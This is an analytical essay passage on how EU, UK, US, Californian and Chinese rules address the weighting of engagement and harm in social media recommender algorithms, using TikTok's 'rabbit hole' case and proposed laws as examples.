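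Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines TikTok's 2025 risk assessment, in which the company accepts that videos within its rules can harm people who watch many similar ones. TikTok uses "dispersion" models to avoid recommending a run of such videos. This resembles a regularisation term R that penalises repetition, but the assessment doesn't state how much repetition TikTok tolerates, so outsiders can't tell how much weight R has.

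The evidence that dispersion works is also weak. TikTok rates the remaining risk as "Medium", partly based on how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that break no rule, so, as Isola points out, the removals can't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok also gives one rating to a broad category that includes long hours of use and comparing oneself with others, so readers can't tell how it rated repetition alone.

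Article 28 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms open to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how to do this. *Protection of minors on online platforms DSA Guidelines*, a summary by the law firm A&L Goodbody, reports that recommenders should not rely on implicit signals such as watch time unless the platform has assessed whether this is in minors' best interests. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which convened the working group behind *Better Feeds*, no earlier regulatory framework had separated such signals from what users deliberately tell a platform. But the guidelines are not legally binding, as Dreyer notes in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, so a platform that relies on watch time does not break the law merely by departing from them.

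### The preliminary findings on TikTok and Meta

The Commission enforces the Act against the largest platforms. A preliminary finding sets out its case against a company, which can then examine the evidence and reply. Only a final decision can establish a breach and bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of annual turnover. In 2026 the Commission issued at least five preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta about feed design or children's safety:

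| Month | Company | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender |
| April | Meta | Under-13s on Facebook and Instagram |
| July | Meta | Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram |
| July | TikTok | Protection of minors' accounts |
| November | TikTok | Repeated recommendation of similar, potentially harmful videos |

The February case against TikTok treated the recommender as one of several features that might be addictive (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The April case concerned who could open an account, not how Meta ranked posts (Galissaire, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, 2026). The headline of Moon's report on the July case against Meta, *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal* (2026), makes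 the case sound settled.

The November case is the most important for regularisation because it concerns the ranking itself. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials called it the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The officials chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, which may look harmless one at a time. With help from psychologists and psychiatrists, they analysed about 20,000 videos and concluded that dispersion was ineffective, refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and pressing "not interested" stopped working after a while.

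The officials also said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm and kept their testing methods secret so platforms couldn't game them. That fits the case for black-box audits with hidden tests, though it means the public can't judge the methods. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Chan (2026) in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*.

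The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users explicitly ask for and to stop relying on viewing time. This would change the objective without prescribing a specific weight. It would help someone who lingers on sad videos but has never asked for them. It would do much less for a girl who follows dozens of weight-loss accounts, because her explicit choices would lead to the same videos as her viewing time. She also needs a limit on repetition.

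### The EU KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act

Two proposals would add more specific duties. Neither is law, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree on each. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

The Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* (Rijo, 2026) describes Article 10, which covers recommenders for under-18s. Platforms would have to give "priority and primary weight" to users' stated preferences and turn off, by default, recommendations based on implicit engagement signals. They could not use personal data collected outside the service or expose minors to suggested content that puts their safety at risk, including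 through repetition. Commission officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired the rule on engagement signals.

"Primary weight" is the closest any of these texts comes to setting λ, and a platform could formally meet that requirement while changing very little. Suppose an app gives stated preferences a weight of 0.6 and engagement a weight of 0.4. Video P scores 0.6 on stated preferences and 0.2 on engagement, which totals 0.44. Video Q scores 0.4 and 0.9, which totals 0.6, so Q ranks first although the user's stated preferences favour P. If stated-preference scores hardly vary between videos, engagement will usually determine the order despite its smaller weight.

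Testing the feed would work better than testing the formula. An auditor could create accounts, ask the app not to show diet videos, and then play every one that appears to the end. If the diet videos keep coming, the app is giving more weight to behaviour than to requests.

The rule also sets only a default. If a 16-year-old can turn engagement signals back on with one tap, and the app asks her to every evening, the rule will protect very few people for long.

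Article 10 would also require platforms to include measures of quality, safety and mental health when they evaluate their recommenders. This could matter more than the ban on signals. Engineers who can't feed viewing time into the ranker can still build many versions of it, test them, and launch the one that teenagers watch longest. Each version would obey the ban, but the company would still be optimising for engagement. Measuring mental health alongside viewing time would make that harder to justify, although the company would still decide how to weigh the two unless the final law specifies it.

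The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November, would protect adults too. It is mainly a consumer law and covers shops as well as apps. Two days before its publication, Isola expected it to require companies to let consumers turn off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Those settings change the interface, not the ranking, so a user who turned off autoplay would still see the serial at the top of the list.

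The Act's definition of a "transactional decision" could extend its reach, because it includes continuing to use a service, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. Consumer law has traditionally dealt with decisions such as whether to buy something. An enforcer could argue that a feed which manipulates people into watching one more video has distorted a transactional decision, though a court might not agree that ordinary ranking is manipulation. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) adds that the Commission could enforce some of the rules itself and fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Act would apply 12 months after entering into force.

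Britain already has a rule that combines a constraint with a penalty. Under Ofcom's children's codes, in effect since July 2025, risky services should keep pornography and content about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders out of children's feeds. They should make other harmful material, such as violent content, less prominent. The codes don't specify how much less, so each company chooses the penalty's weight.

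### The Knight-Georgetown model text

*Better Feeds* recommended that lawmakers address the objective directly. Moehring and colleagues proposed that platforms optimise every user's feed for long-term value by default, even if this reduces short-term engagement. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Modular Legislative Components for Better Algorithmic Feeds* turns the ideas in *Better Feeds* into clauses that legislators can adapt.

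The model text defines long-term user value as outcomes that match the considered, forward-looking preferences a user has expressed to the platform. Companies would learn these preferences from "high-value data", such as settings, searches and survey answers, or from predictions of that data. Likes and dislikes don't qualify, because the text counts them as engagement.

For adults, the text is weaker than the guide, because platforms would only have to offer one recommender optimised on high-value data, and most adults will probably stay with whatever the platform gives them first. Minors would get such a recommender by default, and a platform with too little data for that would have to give them a non-personalised feed instead. But a non-personalised feed can still rank videos by how long the average viewer watches them, so it could show minors the most gripping videos on the service.

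Platforms would also have to publish their weights, but only in four groups ranked by importance. Suppose a recommender has eight weights, two in each group, whose importance is 100, 80, 50, 20, 10, 5, 2 and 1, and the 50 belongs to a term that protects sleep. The company could cut that term's importance to 11 and it would stay in the second group. The grouping protects trade secrets and spares readers a table they can't interpret, but it would hide this 78 per cent cut.

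A more promising disclosure rule would require platforms to publish, each year, the goals and metrics by which they judge the teams that design their recommenders. If a team's main target is time spent, outsiders will know why it tested fifty versions. According to a note to the model text, targets based only on engagement should be cause for alarm.

The text also requires control groups whose recommender stays unchanged for at least 12 months. Every year, the platform would publish its measures of long-term user value for the control groups and for everyone else, and pay for an independent audit of the results. The platform would choose those measures, at least until a regulator wrote more detailed rules.

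A control group can also deprive people of protection. Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old, took his own life in 2022 after TikTok had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg and described by Martin, he was in a control group of about 10 per cent of users. TikTok had withheld from that group changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Nobody can know whether those changes would have saved him. The model text's definition of a control group should make an exception for safety measures, but it doesn't. Companies can test an uncertain improvement on some of their users, but once they have good evidence that a change prevents serious harm, they should give it to everyone.

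### The First Amendment and Section 230

American lawmakers face two obstacles that European ones don't. The First Amendment protects speech, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most liability for what other people post.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court wrote that platforms make expressive choices when they use their own standards to decide which posts to show and in what order. The First Amendment protects those choices. But the Court did not decide whether the amendment also protects feeds that respond only to how users behave. *Is Internet Content Too Engaging?* (Bambauer, 2025) notes that Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned in a separate opinion whether algorithms that maximise profit deserve the same protection.

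A feed that ranks purely by predicted viewing time may have less constitutional protection than one whose designers subtract points for cruel content, because subtracting points expresses the designers' view about what people should see. A state that ordered every platform to subtract those points would be imposing that view. A limit on minutes watched after the user's own bedtime applies regardless of what the videos show, so it should be easier to defend.

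Section 230 raises the separate question of whether a recommendation is the platform's own act. Bambauer reports that most courts had treated recommendations as part of publishing other people's posts, which Section 230 protects, although some claims about defective design had gone ahead. In 2024, however, a federal appeals court held in *Anderson v. TikTok* that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech and that Section 230 didn't cover them. The R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms*, a paper from a free-market think tank, notes that the Supreme Court has so far declined to settle the matter. If a company calls its ranking its own speech to gain First Amendment protection, it becomes harder for it to argue under Section 230 that it is only passing on the speech of others.

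California is testing how far a state can regulate feeds with SB 976, a law that requires a parent's consent before a platform shows a minor a personalised feed. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected most of a request by the trade group NetChoice to block the law. It reasoned partly that whether a feed is expressive depends on how that feed works. TikTok has since lost the first round of its own challenge, according to *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss* (Rijo, 2026), but the Ninth Circuit could still reverse that ruling. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has told the appeals court that personalised feeds are addictive and harm children in many ways, as MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports.

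In September 2026 the state went further and banned personalised feeds and autoplay for under-16s, according to *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s* (Stanciuc, 2026). *California fines platforms up to $50,000 per child served addictive feeds* (Rijo, 2026) explains that only the state can sue. Neither Californian law sets an objective for the recommender. Like the fallback in the model text, a ban on personalisation still allows a platform to show every 15-year-old whatever keeps the average viewer watching longest.

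### The dispute over paternalism and free speech

Critics object that these laws interfere with users as well as companies. Bambauer argues that users have their own right to receive speech, and that personalised feeds help them find what they want among far more posts than anyone could read. She expects courts to require a government to prove that the harm is real and that the restriction directly reduces it, and she thinks the evidence falls short. For example, Meta's internal research on teenage girls found that most users thought Instagram had no effect on them or made things better.

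Her point about evidence is strong, particularly for sleep, which none of the field experiments on ranking measured directly. But the finding about most users doesn't settle whether to legislate, because a law can aim to protect the minority who were worse off. Control groups would supply much of the missing evidence, which is a reason to legislate for measurement first and for caps once someone has shown that a cap would help.

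Bambauer also argues that these laws would weaken competition. In her view TikTok caught up with YouTube by building a better recommender, and when Meta gave some users chronological feeds, they spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. If the law stops newcomers from offering more engaging feeds, today's largest companies will face less competition. This is a good argument against rules that cover only one platform, but it is weaker when the rules cover all of them. Platforms could still compete to find the best videos on whatever interests a user, and would lose only the advantage they gain by keeping people up later than they want.

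The R Street Institute objects that regulating algorithms means regulating speech. It also argues that a system that is right 99.9 per cent of the time would still make 350,000 mistakes a day on a platform with 350 million daily uploads, and that some would hide self-help material from people who need it. The Institute would rather give users more control, including the option of adding outside software to rank their feeds. It is wary even of audits, because governments could use the findings to justify restricting speech.

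Defenders reply that user control has been tried and has failed. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, draws on Amnesty International research in which an account posing as a child went from a few sad videos to suicidal content in less than an hour. Dittmer wants binding design standards that apply by default, with companies having to prove that they comply. In her account, the Digital Services Act instead starts from the companies' own risk reports and leaves regulators to prove that something is wrong. She also criticises social media bans for teenagers as regulating children instead of companies.

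How paternalistic a rule is depends on who can override it. California's one-hour limit is a default that a parent can lift. Under the EU KIDS Act, 13- and 14-year-olds could use social media only through accounts that their parents set up, and for no more than an hour a day. Dreyer notes that parents could shorten that hour but not extend it. A parent who wanted to let a child watch chess lessons all afternoon could do so under California's rule but not under the EU's. The stricter rule makes sense only if lawmakers think that many parents would give in, or that children suffer when all their friends are online.

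No single rule will satisfy both sides. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Youth Personalization Report* (2026) finds that no single measure covers all the risks of personalisation. Each measure it considers has its own drawbacks.

### Who should choose the weight

Economists have long had a name for whoever makes this kind of choice. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, borrow the idea of a social planner, a real or imaginary body that represents society's preferences and decides how much each person's benefit should count:

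welfare = average over users of w(x) × u(x, π)

Here u(x, π) is how well user x does under policy π, and w(x) is the importance the planner gives that user. Unlike λ, w(x) determines whose gains and losses matter most.

Suppose the app's late-night serial makes 90 users better off by 1 each and 10 users worse off by 6 each. If everyone counts equally, the total is 90 − 60 = 30, so the planner keeps recommending it. If the 10 count double, the total is 90 − 120 = −30, and the planner stops. The decision changes once the weight on the 10 passes 1.5. Rosenfeld and Xu stress that equal weights are also a choice. An engineer who penalises average harm gives a child's lost sleep the same weight as an adult's, perhaps without noticing.

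Platforms now usually decide both what a term protects and how much weight it gets. They have the data and can respond within days when a weight stops working. But they earn money from engagement and, like Spotify and YouTube, may not reveal what a term protects.

Users are the best judges of many of their own interests. For example, a user knows when he has to get up, and no official should choose his bedtime. But users can't choose well about harms they don't recognise, and young children can't choose well about most harms. One person's settings also have almost no effect on what creators make, and no user should have the final say on harm to other people.

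A legislature can legitimately decide whom to protect and from what, because voters can remove its members, but it is poorly suited to revising the weight λ repeatedly. A regulator can revise its rules more often and hire people who understand them, but it answers to voters only indirectly, and companies will lobby it.

In the most sensible arrangement, the legislature would name the interest and the people it covers. The regulator would publish a cap and a way of measuring it, and check the result with its own sample. The platform's engineers would then set λ at whatever level meets the cap, much as YouTube's software does for its own targets. Adults could loosen the protection where only their own interests are at stake, preferably during the day rather than late at night. Nobody outside the company would have to know or approve λ, which also avoids most of the trouble with units.

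This arrangement suits sleep, which people can measure without judging content, but is much less suited to polarisation. A regulator that capped political hostility would have to decide which posts were hostile, including posts about the government that appointed it.

### When the state's interests enter the term

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, show how regulation can both protect users and control them. They forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. They also require platforms to let users turn off recommendations based on personal characteristics and delete the labels attached to them. These provisions resemble what European reformers want.

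The same rules require platforms to uphold "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy". Platforms must prominently display content that fits those values on home pages, in lists of trending searches and in pop-up windows. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also register their algorithms with the authorities. In the notation used for regularisation, the platform's task becomes to

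maximise E(π) − λ₁R₁(π) − λ₂R₂(π)

where R₁ is compulsive use and R₂ is distance from what the state wants people to see. An engineer could merge the two into a single "harm" score. A user whose feed no longer includes videos of a protest would then have no way of telling whether the app was protecting her sleep or the government.

Democracies can face a version of this problem too. The R Street Institute describes a 2021 US Senate bill that could have made platforms liable for promoting health misinformation and would have let a cabinet secretary decide what counted as misinformation. It also describes laws in Texas and Florida meant to stop platforms from removing some kinds of political speech. The TikTok case is about sad videos, which are a reasonable concern when the viewer is a depressed teenager. But war reports are sad too, and a government that disliked the coverage could ask for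 a limit on distressing videos.

Lawmakers can reduce this risk by requiring a separate name, measure and published result for each penalty, so that nobody can disguise R₂ as part of R₁. They can also define harm, where possible, by its effect on the user rather than by the video's subject. For example, a government would find it hard to suppress news of a massacre with a rule that counts only the minutes people watch after their own bedtimes.
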